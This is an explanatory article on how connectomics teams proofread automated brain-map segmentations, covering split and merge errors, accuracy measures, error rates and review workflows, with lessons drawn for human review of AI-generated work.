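# Lessons from connectomics proofreading for human oversight of AI-generated work

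## How brain maps are made from images, and why people correct them

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps how nerve cells connect to one another. Researchers photograph brain tissue with electron microscopes and use software to trace each cell through the images. They then proofread the result, which means finding and fixing the software's mistakes. The map of a single fly brain took about three million corrections. People who work with AI now face a similar task, because AI systems produce more text, code and decisions than anyone can read. Connectomics has a long, quantified record of people checking machine output on a similar scale.

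A neuron, or nerve cell, has long, thin branches and a cell body that contains the nucleus. In mammals, branches called dendrites collect incoming signals and a branch called the axon carries outgoing ones, but in flies most branches do some of both. A synapse is a contact where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. The sending side is called presynaptic and the receiving side postsynaptic. All the synapses from neuron A to neuron B make up one connection, which may contain a single synapse or more than a thousand.

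A connectome is a wiring diagram of these connections. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reserve the word for a diagram of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain, though many neuroscientists also use it for smaller pieces. The first connectome appeared in 1986 and covered the 302 neurons of a nematode worm, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that produced the worm map. A fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons, so software has to do most of the tracing.

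### From tissue to wiring diagram

The process is easiest to follow with one cell. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project's map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. The cell is a pyramidal neuron from that block, a common type in the cortex, in the upper layers of the primary visual area.

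First, a cutting machine sliced the block of tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, roughly two thousand times thinner than a hair. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several sections in a row would leave a gap in every branch that crossed them. Five electron microscopes then spent about six months photographing 26,652 of the sections, which produced two petabytes of data. The pyramidal neuron now appeared as separate outlines across many images, large where a section passed through the cell body and tiny where it crossed a branch.

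Some projects don't handle loose sections. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes mapping a male fly's nervous system by shaving the face of the tissue with an ion beam and imaging each fresh surface. Seven microscopes did this over 13 months.

The next step is alignment. The mouse images consisted of about 95 million tiles. Software stitched them into one picture per section and roughly aligned the stack, and a neural network then estimated, pixel by pixel, how far each section had shifted relative to its neighbour. Sections crack and fold during cutting. The fine alignment could correct the distortion around a fold but could not restore the tissue hidden inside it, and Bae and colleagues identify large folds as the main cause of errors in the later tracing.

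Segmentation, the third step, divides the stacked images into pieces that should each be one cell. The stack is a grid of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A neural network estimates how likely neighbouring voxels are to belong to the same cell, which is called their affinity. Software groups voxels with high affinity into small pieces, then joins touching pieces into larger segments when the average affinity along their shared border is above a cutoff. A low cutoff joins more of the pieces that belong together but also more that do not, while a high cutoff leaves cells in fragments.

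Some teams deal with this by starting cautiously. In *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, the software first produced deliberately small pieces with almost no false joins, then assembled them into larger units. The software used flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and spread to the rest of the same object (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The male fly map relied on the same method.

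In a separate step, a program marks synapses in the images and assigns the two sides of each one to whichever segments lie there. In the mouse block it found 524 million. Bae and colleagues compared the detections with 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand, and estimated that 96% of the detections were real and that the program had found 89% of the real synapses. On a smaller set of 191, it picked the right pair of cells 98% of the time. These figures describe only the detector, and if a segment is wrong, a correctly detected synapse is still attributed to the wrong cell.

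Human proofreaders correct the segmentation's errors. A proofreader opens a segment in a viewer that shows its three-dimensional shape beside the original images, then makes edits that either join two segments or divide one. The dendrites of the mouse neurons needed little proofreading, since the automatic segmentation had already assigned about 99% of their incoming synapses to the right cell. Axons were slower to proofread because they are thin and long, and each took between 100 and 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits in a week, so a single axon can take from a day to a couple of weeks.

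In the last step, Bae and colleagues put the images, segments and synapse tables online, with an updated version every three months. Anyone can look up the pyramidal neuron and find that it has 1,412 outgoing synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to an object with exactly one nucleus, meaning a cell that researchers can identify. The other 359 end on orphan fragments, segments that nobody has attached to an identified neuron. People have finished proofreading this cell, but a quarter of its targets are still unknown because its neighbours need more work.

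### Split and merge errors

Proofreaders work almost entirely on two kinds of mistake. The images they check are like photographs of a thick bundle of cables that has been sliced crosswise into a thousand thin discs. Each cable appears as a small circle in every photograph, and the task is to colour the circles so that each cable has its own colour from end to end. If a cable is red up to photograph 600 and blue from there on, that is a split error, in which one neuron becomes two segments. If two cables touch in photograph 600 and both are red afterwards, that is a merge error, in which parts of two cells become one segment.

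Software can falsely merge two cells that touch at only one point. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Eyewire II*, a map of mouse retina, give the example of two cells of different types that the software had fused at one spot. In the fly brain map of Dorkenwald and colleagues, who count only connections of at least five synapses, a neuron receives signals from a median of 11 neurons and sends signals to a median of 13. If the software merged two neurons with these numbers of partners and no partners in common, it would assign all 48 of their connections to a single cell that does not exist, with 22 inputs and 26 outputs. Anyone tracing signals through that cell would count 572 routes from an input to an output, of which only 286 are real.

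A split does more limited damage. The neuron's record loses the synapses on the missing piece, but its remaining connections are correct.

Merges were common in the mouse data. Bae and colleagues found 7,050 segments with more than one nucleus, which together contained 17,753 neurons. These neurons had to be separated before anyone could analyse them, and people and error-detecting software have separated almost all of them. By comparison, the dataset now has 84,035 individually segmented neurons.

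Where splits fall depends on anatomy. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* (Schneider-Mizell, Gerhard and colleagues, 2016) divides fly neurons into a main backbone, which contains microtubules (fine internal tubes), and many small twigs that branch off it and contain none. Most incoming synapses sit on twigs, and missing twigs accounted for 96% of the errors in the paper's reconstructions. Strongly connected neurons spread their synapses over several twigs, however, so losing one twig usually weakens a connection in the map without deleting it.

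The FlyWire project, which produced the whole-brain map of Dorkenwald and colleagues, planned its proofreading around this anatomy. Proofreaders concentrated on backbones and added twigs only when they came across them or a researcher wanted a particular one. In the finished map, about 94% of detected presynaptic sites lie on proofread neurons, but only about 45% of postsynaptic sites do. Most of the remaining postsynaptic sites are on orphan fragments.

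Proofreaders also need a place to start on each neuron. The cell body is the obvious choice, but many sensory neurons have theirs outside the brain. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which describes another fly map, the team therefore marked every neuron visible in 47 cross-sections through the nerves and worked inwards from there.

### The main projects

Five projects come up repeatedly in work on proofreading.

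- Eyewire is an online game in which volunteers reconstruct neurons from images of mouse retina and zebrafish hindbrain. Its successor, Eyewire II (June 2026), covers almost a square millimetre of mouse retina. Over 12 months, 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers proofread more than 25,000 of its estimated 100,000 cells in three major classes.
- The hemibrain (September 2020) is a map of part of a female fly's brain, led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021) puts it at roughly 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections between them.
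- FlyWire (October 2024) covers the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million underlying images, as reported in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Trained members of the public could edit the map alongside scientists, an arrangement that The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists* likens to Wikipedia.
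- MICrONS (April 2025) is the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described above, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. People have proofread only part of it, including the axons of 1,433 neurons to varying lengths.
- The male fly central nervous system joins a brain to its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. It has about 166,700 neurons and took an estimated 44 person-years to proofread. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published the final version in September 2026.

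### Proofreading as a case of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let limited human effort supervise AI output that is too large or too difficult to check item by item. Proofreading brain maps is a good example of supervising output that is too large, and people were doing it before language models made the problem familiar.

The automated reconstruction is often right, but it makes more errors on some types of cell than on others. In Eyewire II, half of the proofread bipolar cells, which are small and compact, needed no edits, while the median retinal ganglion cell, which is larger and more complex, needed 41. Reviewers would miss serious errors if they trusted every reconstruction, but they would spend much of their time on cells that were already correct if they inspected them all with equal care.

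People cannot inspect everything. FlyWire's images contain around 130 million automatically detected synapses, and nobody proofread them by hand. Dorkenwald and colleagues ignored connections of fewer than five synapses in most of their analyses, accepting that they would miss some real ones. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) describes proofreading as the dominant cost of making a map, so teams have a strong practical reason to find out where human attention helps most.

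Connectomics projects also have the records needed to study proofreading. The version of FlyWire behind the 2024 map incorporates 3,013,513 edits, and the MICrONS release of September 2024 contains 1,046,656, some of them made by software. When a FlyWire user marked a neuron as complete, the system stored the neuron's state, so the team could measure how much it changed with further proofreading. Few organisations that review AI-written text or code are likely to have comparable records.

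A method that works on neurons may not work on a legal brief or a software patch. A branch belongs to one cell or another, and a reviewer in doubt can go back to the images. Much AI-generated work has no such reference, so each step of the comparison needs testing against measured results before anyone builds a review process on it.

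## Deciding which errors matter and measuring them

A brain map's measured accuracy depends on what people count, which may be voxels, lengths of cable, synapses or the corrections the map still needs. *RhoanaNet Pipeline* (2016), which describes an automated reconstruction system, reports that researchers had found it difficult to agree on a measure. Biologists liked quantities that are easy to picture, such as the distance software can trace without a mistake, while benchmarks needed more rigorous definitions. Several measures remain in use, and they can score the same mistake very differently.

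The differences are easy to see in an imaginary neuron with 1,000 micrometres of cable and 100 synapses. The software traces it correctly except for one side branch, which it leaves as a separate segment. The branch is thin, so it has only 1% of the neuron's volume but 10% of its length and 10% of its synapses.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most measures compare the software's output with a ground truth, the answer that evaluators treat as correct, usually because experts made it. For a single neuron, the comparison sorts volume into three amounts. True positives (TP) are the volume that the software correctly gave to the neuron. False positives (FP) are volume that it added from other cells, and false negatives (FN) are volume that it left out. Then:

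precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Merges lower precision and splits lower recall. The imaginary neuron has a precision of 100% and a recall of 99%, so its F1 score is 99.5%, half a point below perfect, even though it has lost a tenth of its synapses.

F1 also stays the same when precision and recall are swapped. A segment that misses a tenth of its neuron's volume but includes nothing else scores 94.7%, and so does a segment that contains the whole neuron but is one-tenth foreign tissue. The second error is usually worse for a wiring diagram.

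A map can score very well by volume and still have large gaps. FlyWire's neurons scored 99.2% by volume when experts rechecked a sample, but more than half of the postsynaptic sites in that brain are not on a proofread neuron.

### Variation of information

Plaza (2018), in *Focused Proofreading*, prefers a measure from information theory called variation of information, partly because its results are easier to interpret. For a segmentation S and a ground truth G it is:

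VI = H(S|G) + H(G|S)

H stands for entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. H(S|G) is the average uncertainty about which segment contains a random voxel when its true neuron is known. If every neuron is in one piece, there is no uncertainty, so this term measures splits. H(G|S) measures merges, because it is the average uncertainty about which true neuron the voxel belongs to when its segment is known.

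For one neuron, the split term is the sum of −p log₂ p over its pieces, where p is each piece's share of the neuron's volume. If the software cuts a neuron into equal halves, each half contributes 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit. A 90/10 cut gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. The imaginary neuron's 99/1 cut gives only 0.08 bits. The score for a whole dataset weights each neuron by its share of the total volume, so cutting a neuron in half adds 0.01 bits if that neuron makes up 1% of the data.

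The weighting makes mistakes in big cells dominate the score. Rough borders between cells also add to it, though they rarely affect the wiring, so Plaza suggests trimming voxels near the surface of each cell before comparing. Fusing two equal neurons raises VI by as much as halving one neuron of their combined size. The two errors damage a wiring diagram quite differently, so it makes sense to report the split and merge terms separately.

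Plaza's main change is to count synapses instead of voxels. The formula stays the same, but p becomes a piece's share of the neuron's synapses. The imaginary neuron is now split 90/10, so its penalty rises from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. Plaza argues that every difference in this version corresponds to a concrete change in the connectome, which is not true of voxels. The choice also affects which corrections look most valuable, since one that greatly improves the volume score may barely change the synapse score.

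Even the synapse version doesn't distinguish between missing ten synapses from ten different partners, each of which still has other contacts with the neuron, and missing all ten synapses of a single connection.

A total can also hide how errors are distributed across neurons. Plaza therefore proposes setting a limit on the error allowed in each neuron and considering the work complete when few enough neurons exceed it. A thousand trivial differences spread over a thousand neurons would pass this test, even if they added up to more error than one badly broken cell.

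### Expected run length

Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) describes expected run length as the distance one can trace a neuron before hitting a mistake. Engineers use a similar measure for machines, the average time between failures. To calculate it, evaluators reduce each neuron to a skeleton, a set of lines along the middle of its branches. *Efficient Connectivity-Preserving Instance Segmentation with Supervoxel-Based Loss Function* (2025) gives the formula for one neuron as:

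ERL = Σ |C| × |C| / |E|

Here |C| is the length of each correctly traced stretch and |E| is the length of the whole skeleton, so |C| / |E| is the chance that a randomly chosen point falls in that stretch. The imaginary neuron has stretches of 900 and 100 micrometres, so its expected run length is 900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1, or 820 micrometres. If the cut were in the middle instead, it would be 500 micrometres. Dividing by the neuron's length gives normalised scores of 0.82 and 0.5, which can be compared across short and long cells.

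Common versions of this score give no credit for cable in a merged segment. One false join at the tip of a branch can reduce a perfectly traced neuron's score from 1,000 micrometres to zero. This penalty is deliberate, but it makes the score sensitive to small errors, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether a few merges or many splits lowered it.

Length is also a poor guide to synapses in flies, because short twigs carry most of the inputs. *RhoanaNet Pipeline* points out that measures of error-free length typically ignore mistakes shorter than a chosen minimum. Simple error counts also depend on a cutoff. That paper's example needed 131 joins and 23 divisions to correct every error above 0.0054 cubic micrometres, and a lower cutoff could only have raised the count.

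### Measured error rates

The most recent figures come from Eyewire II, the map of mouse retina. Ströh and colleagues recorded how many edits each cell needed after automatic segmentation and how long the editing took. Three of the rows below cover amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory neurons that connect other cells within the retina. Their names describe how widely their branches spread.

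| Cell type | Median edits per cell | Median editing time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow-field amacrine | 14 | 19 |
| Medium-field amacrine | 33 | 34 |
| Wide-field amacrine | 35 | 41 |
| Retinal ganglion | 41 | 39 |

An average over all these cells would be little use for planning, because it would depend mainly on which types people had chosen to proofread. The team had finished about 90% of the expected ganglion cells but only 16% of the bipolar cells. It estimated that the finished cells made up 25% of the total and had taken 35% of the effort.

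Ströh and colleagues excluded cells with fewer than two edits when they calculated the two-minute figure for bipolar cells, and at least half of the bipolar cells needed no edits. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long a person takes to check a cell that needs no edits, which could be the larger part of the job for anyone reviewing mostly correct output. FlyWire's records suggest that such checking takes appreciable time. Dorkenwald and colleagues timed 29,135 proofreading tasks and found that the time per edit was much higher in tasks with fewer than five edits. Their overall estimate was 79 seconds per edit.

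Edit counts also don't reflect the size of an error, since attaching a tiny twig and separating two whole neurons may each take one edit. And they leave out errors that nobody notices.

Edit counts are still good evidence of progress. The average ganglion cell needed 55 edits in Eyewire II, compared with about 9,250 proofreading actions in the first Eyewire, where thousands of volunteers took around a year to finish 400 such cells. The two projects used different procedures, so the roughly 170-fold difference is not a like-for-like comparison, but a gap that large mostly reflects better segmentation. The newer software's developers also chose to accept more splits in order to reduce false merges. They deliberately made the software cut up mitochondria, small structures inside cells, because doing so had that effect.

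*The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, published in October 2025, reports an expert review of 500 randomly selected neurons of one common type. Six of them, or 1.2%, had merged with another cell or a piece of axon. With only six cases, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. The group was also favourable, because it included only cells with at least 200 micrometres of both axon and dendrite. Some other types had such dense branches that manual review was very difficult, and the team checked only ten cells of each. Error rates are hardest to estimate well where the material is hardest to read, and one would expect more errors there too.

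In 2018, *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* reported an average error-free length of 1.1 millimetres in a zebra finch brain, with four mergers in a test set containing 97 millimetres of cable. The field regarded this as a breakthrough. It was about ten times better than earlier methods on the same images, though it took much more computing. For comparison, the average neuron in FlyWire is 0.69 millimetres long in the optic lobes and 2.13 millimetres in the central brain.

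Even low error rates produce many errors at this scale. At four mergers per 97 millimetres, FlyWire's 149 metres of cable would contain about 6,000. This is only an illustration, because error rates depend on the species, the tissue preparation and the microscope. Flood-filling networks are still in use. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, from 2025, describes training them on images from light microscopes and calls their accuracy state of the art.

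### FlyWire's missing inputs and the five-synapse rule

The most direct measure of a finished map's completeness is the attachment rate, the share of detected synaptic sites on segments that people have marked as proofread. The imaginary neuron would have a rate of 90%. FlyWire's rates are 93.7% for presynaptic sites but only 44.7% for postsynaptic sites, because its proofreaders mostly did not proofread the twigs.

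The attachment rate rises even when a proofreader joins an orphan fragment to the wrong neuron, so it does not measure accuracy. It also excludes synapses that the detection software missed. That software was trained on three small cubes from one region of the fly brain, containing 1,965 synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues warn that it performs worse on some cell types, especially sensory neurons.

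A synapse can appear in the wiring diagram only if both of its sides are attached. If the two sides are attached independently, the chance that both are is 0.937 × 0.447, or about 0.42. The map retains 54.5 million of roughly 130 million detected synapses, which is also about 0.42.

The five-synapse rule that Dorkenwald and colleagues apply removes more. It guards against scattered false detections, which are unlikely to occur five times between the same two cells. But the distribution of synapse counts has no natural gap for a cutoff, and the team calls its choice "reasonable but arbitrary". A companion study of the optic lobes used a cutoff of two synapses. The public data have no cutoff, so other researchers can set their own.

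To estimate how often the rule excludes a connection, suppose that each of the connection's synapses survives with probability 0.42, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that enough of them survive to meet different cutoffs.

| True synapses in the connection | At least 1 survives | At least 2 survive | At least 5 survive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 93% | 70% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 96% | 42% |
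| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |

A ten-synapse connection almost always leaves some trace, but it passes the five-synapse rule less than half the time. This fits the claim by Dorkenwald and colleagues that the reconstruction is good enough to detect nearly all connections of more than nine synapses, if "detect" means finding any trace. The absence of a connection from the thresholded map is therefore weak evidence that two neurons are unconnected, unless the connection would have been large.

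More proofreading would improve these odds, but slowly. Raising postsynaptic attachment from 44.7% to 50% would require work on more than 700,000 fragments. At 79 seconds each, that is nearly eight person-years, and it would raise a ten-synapse connection's chance of reaching the five-synapse cutoff from 42% to about 54%. Lowering the cutoff to four would raise that chance to 67% without more proofreading, but would admit more false connections. The better choice depends on whether missing connections or false ones would do the user more harm.

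This calculation depends heavily on the synapses being lost independently of one another. If all ten sat on a single twig, they would survive or disappear together, and the chance of finding at least one would drop from 99.6% to 42%. How well the map tolerates missing twigs therefore depends on how neurons arrange their synapses.

### Where human tracers make mistakes

Schneider-Mizell and colleagues measured that arrangement in fly larvae, along with the errors people make when they trace neurons by hand. They traced six interconnected neurons using their usual method, which was to trace each neuron once and then have team members review and correct it. For comparison, four people independently traced all six, and software combined their versions into a consensus. An expert then examined every place where the two results disagreed to produce a reference version, which had 1,341 input synapses.

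The usual method had made 98 errors, 95 on twigs and three on backbones. Tracers had missed or cut short 89 twigs and wrongly extended six. The error rate was one per 16.2 micrometres of twig and one per 375.8 micrometres of backbone.

People seem to have missed most of the twigs through lapses of attention, while the backbone errors tended to occur where the images were ambiguous. Better concentration would not have fixed the badly aligned neighbouring sections in one case or the dark deposit covering the branch in another.

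The omissions did little harm. More than 40 of the missed or shortened twigs had no effect on connectivity. Because of the rest, the map missed about 8% of the six neurons' input synapses. The usual method and the consensus still produced the same connections among the six cells, and differed only in how many synapses each connection had.

This result arose because nearly all connections with three or more synapses in the motor neurons studied reached several twigs, so tracers could miss one twig and still find the connection. A typical twig was one micrometre long and held one input synapse. Tracers missed about 12% of twigs. If they missed twigs independently, they would lose about 1.4% of connections that use two twigs and about 0.2% of those that use three. From the measured spread of synapses, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues estimated that their method finds more than 99% of connections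 with at least three synapses.

They also tested whether it was reasonable to treat the errors as independent. If errors clustered in difficult patches of tissue, several twigs of the same connection might be missed together. The team compared the distances between missed branches with those in 1,000 random arrangements and found little sign of clustering. This supports the assumption behind the estimate, though the evidence comes from only six neurons.

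Repetition also protects against false connections. The team simulated wrongly attaching a large twig with 20 synapses to a motor neuron, with the false inputs falling at random on nearby axons. A false connection of two or more synapses was unlikely to appear in the matching neurons on both sides of the body, so the team concluded that it could trust connections of that size found on both sides.

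Backbones have no such protection. A single large branch may hold all of a neuron's synapses in one region of the brain, so losing it can remove whole groups of partners. Connections with only one or two synapses are also vulnerable. The numbers apply to fly larvae, and Schneider-Mizell and colleagues say researchers must measure the spread of synapses separately for each species, and even for different regions and cell types, before deciding how many omissions to accept.

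### Defining errors by their effect

The same missing twig can be harmless in one study and serious in another. Someone asking whether two neurons are strongly connected can usually ignore it, but someone simulating brain activity may not be able to, because such models often assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. Attachment rates vary between brain regions, so the simulation could make some pathways too weak relative to others. Plaza acknowledges this dependence on the study's purpose and tells readers who define a connectome differently to change the measures accordingly.

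People who review AI-generated work should also decide which errors matter before they start counting them. A program with one faulty line in 10,000 is 99.99% correct by line count, whether the fault is a misspelt comment or a broken password check. Weighting each line by what it does would distinguish these faults, much as counting synapses distinguishes a stretch of neuron that has none from a branch that receives many.

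Reviewers also need to know how much the final use relies on any single piece of information. A summary that rests on ten independent studies will probably still be sound if it misreports one of them. But if a contract states a payment date only once, an error in that date will mislead the person who has to pay, even if the average error rate across the document is low.

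## Turning review into small decisions

Once a team has decided which errors matter, it has to divide the corrections into tasks. Large fly projects begin by sorting the work by type of error, rather than asking each person to fix everything wrong with a whole neuron. Most of the staff do the same kind of task before moving on to the next kind together. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, which covers the visual part of the male fly's brain, explains that people work more efficiently on large batches of similar tasks and can help each other with difficult cases.

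### Cleaving, focused proofreading and orphan linking

*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes three main workflows. Cleaving, which means dividing false merges, comes early because false merges get in the way of later work. In the visual-system project, proofreaders used a three-dimensional viewer to check the 50,000 segments with the most synapses for signs that two cells had been fused. If they noticed a missing branch, they marked it for later and carried on.

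*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes a similar process used by the hemibrain team. A proofreader who found an unusual shape marked points that should belong to different neurons. The software redrew the division immediately, so the proofreader could see the result and try something else. Segments with more complicated problems went back into the queue for another check.

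Proofreaders then join the largest pieces into recognisable neurons. Many small fragments remain, and the quickest way for people to attach them is focused proofreading, in which the software proposes joining two segments at a particular spot. The viewer shows that spot from several angles, and the proofreader accepts or rejects the join with one click. Most proposals are joins that the segmentation software scored a little too low to make by itself. In the male fly data that Huang and colleagues used, about one in five proposals was correct.

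Orphan linking is for fragments without a good proposal. The proofreader receives a fragment and follows it through the images until reaching an identified neuron or giving up. Huang and colleagues estimate that one person completes about 200 of these searches a day. The visual-system team tried to attach every fragment with more than 50 synapses but could not place 1,095 of them. Millions of smaller fragments also remained unattached.

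A single cell can require many searches. For *A comprehensive neuroanatomical survey of the Drosophila Lobula Plate Tangential Neurons*, a team spent several months linking orphans to 58 visual neurons. The team aimed to identify the partners for 40% of each neuron's outgoing connections, but lowered the target to 30% for any neuron that would have needed more than 1,000 joins. At 200 searches a day, 1,000 joins would take one person a working week, even if every search succeeded. Teams therefore use focused proofreading wherever they can and link orphans only for what is left.

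### Why segmentations lean towards splits

Repairing a false merge usually takes more work than repairing a split, so developers often set the software to join pieces cautiously, which leaves more splits. Plaza recorded the difference in staff time during a 2014 reconstruction of part of the fly's medulla, a region that processes vision. In the table, session time is the total time people spent on a task, and working time excludes ordinary distractions and pauses to ask for help.

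| Task | Session hours | Working hours | Working share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Focused decisions and orphan tracing | 3,374 | 2,934 | 87% |
| Checking suspicious synaptic connections | 226 | 198 | 88% |
| Dividing merged segments | 756 | 495 | 66% |

Plaza suggests that we could read this share as a "frustration factor", because people take more breaks from tasks they find difficult. Each of the project's 216 blocks of tissue needed only tens of divisions, but these took an average of 3.5 hours per block. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the 87% combines yes-or-no decisions with the more open-ended work of tracing orphans.

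How cautious the software should be about merging segments depends on how long each kind of error takes to repair. *NeuVue* (Xenes, Kitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts working on mouse cortex took an average of 25.6 minutes to separate a segment containing several neurons. An orphan search takes about 2.4 minutes if a person does 200 in an eight-hour day. These figures come from different animals and software, so they give only a rough ratio. They suggest that a less cautious setting saves work if each extra merged segment spares people more than about ten searches.

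The hemibrain team had developed faster ways to find and divide merges, so it let the software join segments much more aggressively. The expected run length rose from 163 to 585 micrometres, while the share of cable in segments with at least one merge rose from 0.25% to 27.6%. The visual-system team also tolerated some merges, but it prevented many by marking cell bodies and nerve fibres in advance and blocking the software from joining segments with different marks. A team that accepts more merges has to be confident of finding them, because any it misses will stay in the finished map.

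### The guided proofreading study

By 2017, researchers knew that proofreaders spent most of their time looking for errors rather than fixing them. *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (Haehn, Kaynig and colleagues, 2017) describes software that searches for likely errors. A neural network estimates how likely each boundary between segments is to be false, and the program shows the user the most suspicious boundaries first, each with a suggested correction.

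The team recruited 20 people who had never worked with electron microscope images. Ten used the new system, and ten used proposals from Plaza's older ranking method. Both groups had the same interface, a five-minute explanation and three minutes of practice. They then had 30 minutes to correct the segmentation of the same small piece of mouse cortex, which contained 322 splits and 10 merges. Haehn and colleagues also reused results from an earlier study, in which novices corrected the same segmentation under the same conditions but had to find the errors themselves.

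The table gives the median variation of information, in bits, before and after correction. Lower is better.

| Who or what made the corrections | Result |
|---|---:|
| Nobody (starting point) | 0.476 |
| Novices searching freely | 0.535 |
| Novices with the older ranking | 0.469 |
| Novices with guided proposals | 0.424 |
| Experts with the older ranking | 0.439 |
| Experts with guided proposals | 0.396 |
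| Software accepting high-scoring guided proposals | 0.398 |
| A simulated perfect user with guided proposals | 0.342 |

Novices who searched freely made the map worse. They also took about 30 seconds per correction, compared with five or six seconds for people answering yes-or-no questions.

The ranking used to choose proposals also mattered. The two groups of ten used identical screens, but the group given guided proposals reduced the error 7.5 times as fast. People using the older ranking looked at 423 proposals on average and accepted 46, while those in the guided group looked at 353 and accepted 107. Three people using the older ranking made the map worse, while everyone in the guided group improved it. The older method may have been at a disadvantage because Plaza had developed it on fly images with much finer spacing between slices.

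Automatic acceptance did about as well as the experts, but only two experts used each tool. They also had to stop after half an hour, while the software could work through the whole list. The simulated perfect user accepted a correction only if it brought the map closer to the ground truth. Its score shows that the guided list contained many useful corrections that the experts either rejected or didn't reach.

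The test volume was only about 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres and ten slices deep. Segmentation software has improved greatly since 2017, so proofreaders now see fewer easy errors, and the 7.5-fold advantage may not carry over. The study is better evidence that untrained people can make useful corrections when software finds plausible errors for them.

### Interface design and reviewer fatigue

Haehn and colleagues showed reviewers the existing segmentation and the proposed correction side by side, without revealing which was which. Reviewers might otherwise have favoured the existing version because it was already in place, or the correction because the software had suggested it. They also saw the image without any colouring, so they could look at the cell borders directly. One click on either option recorded the choice and opened the next case.

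Novices' results began to get worse after about 300 corrections, roughly 25 minutes into the session at their average pace. They may have been tired, but the program showed its most confident proposals first, so the later ones were also harder to judge. The study can't separate the two explanations. Shorter sessions would help with tiredness, but if the good proposals have run out, the list should end. Placing some easy cases late in the list would help a team tell which problem it has.

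Default answers also affect what people check. *SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues) describes a newer tool that shows reviewers synapses as a grid of small image tiles. The reviewer marks the ones that look wrong or doubtful, and the program records all the others as correct when the reviewer moves to the next page. This saves many clicks when most detections are right, but a synapse nobody looked at gets the same label as one somebody examined carefully.

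SynAnno separates finding an error from naming it and fixing it. Reviewers first scan the tiles and mark suspected errors, then assign each one an error type, and only then redraw anything. While assigning types, they see the marked synapses again and can change any of them back to correct. In a survey after sessions of about an hour, six of seven experienced users agreed that the tool made proofreading more efficient. This is evidence that they liked the workflow, but showing how much work it saves would require a timed comparison.

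### Why merge errors are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions

Software can propose a join just by picking two existing segments, but to propose a division it has to invent a boundary that is missing from the segmentation. Most of the many ways to cut a branching, three-dimensional object in two are wrong.

Haehn and colleagues generated 50 possible boundaries through each segment by starting from random points on opposite sides. Their network then scored each boundary as if it were a real one. The approach was not very successful. In a volume that contained 10 merges, novices marked an average of 1.9 for correction, and experts marked 2. In a larger dataset, the software reported 151 merges, but only 17 of the corrections would have improved the map. When it made the highest-scoring divisions automatically, 6 helped and 30 did harm, although the overall effect was negligible.

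Xenes and colleagues tried a more developed version on the mouse cortex. An algorithm looked for the place where two neurons had fused and suggested how to divide them. Proofreaders saw a preview of the result and could confirm the division, say it needed adjustment, report a different error nearby, reject it or say they were unsure. Experts and novices both took about 90 seconds per case.

More than half of the proposed divisions seem to have needed more than a quick answer. The first round had 7,515 proposals, and the team went on to complete 4,480 slower tasks. If the location was roughly right but the cut was not, an expert adjusted it, which took 6.8 minutes on average. If the algorithm had missed the error, an expert searched along the suspect path and made the division by hand, which took 6.5 minutes.

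The whole process took about 40 minutes of human time for each neuron it separated. When proofreaders instead divided merged segments themselves, one at a time and with some help from software, they needed only about 10 minutes per neuron. Much of the difference arose because five or six novices had reviewed each of their sites as a precaution. But based on the hours in the project's records, the process would still have taken about 21 minutes per neuron if one person had reviewed each of those sites at the experts' average speed.

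The comparison was not controlled, because the team had improved its software by the time it did the faster work, and the proofreaders had gained experience from judging hundreds of proposals. But it shows how an individual decision can be quick while the process around it is slow. A person who has already found a merge and understood the shapes involved can often fix it immediately. If they pass it on, the next person has to work out the shapes again.

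Recent AI systems have had similar trouble with merges. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) found that language models did surprisingly well when asked whether to join two segments, or which of several segments to join, but struggled to identify merge errors. According to *ContactCut* (Ko, Jeong and Wang, 2026), researchers have since reported human-level performance at identifying merge errors, but nobody has shown comparable performance at correcting them.

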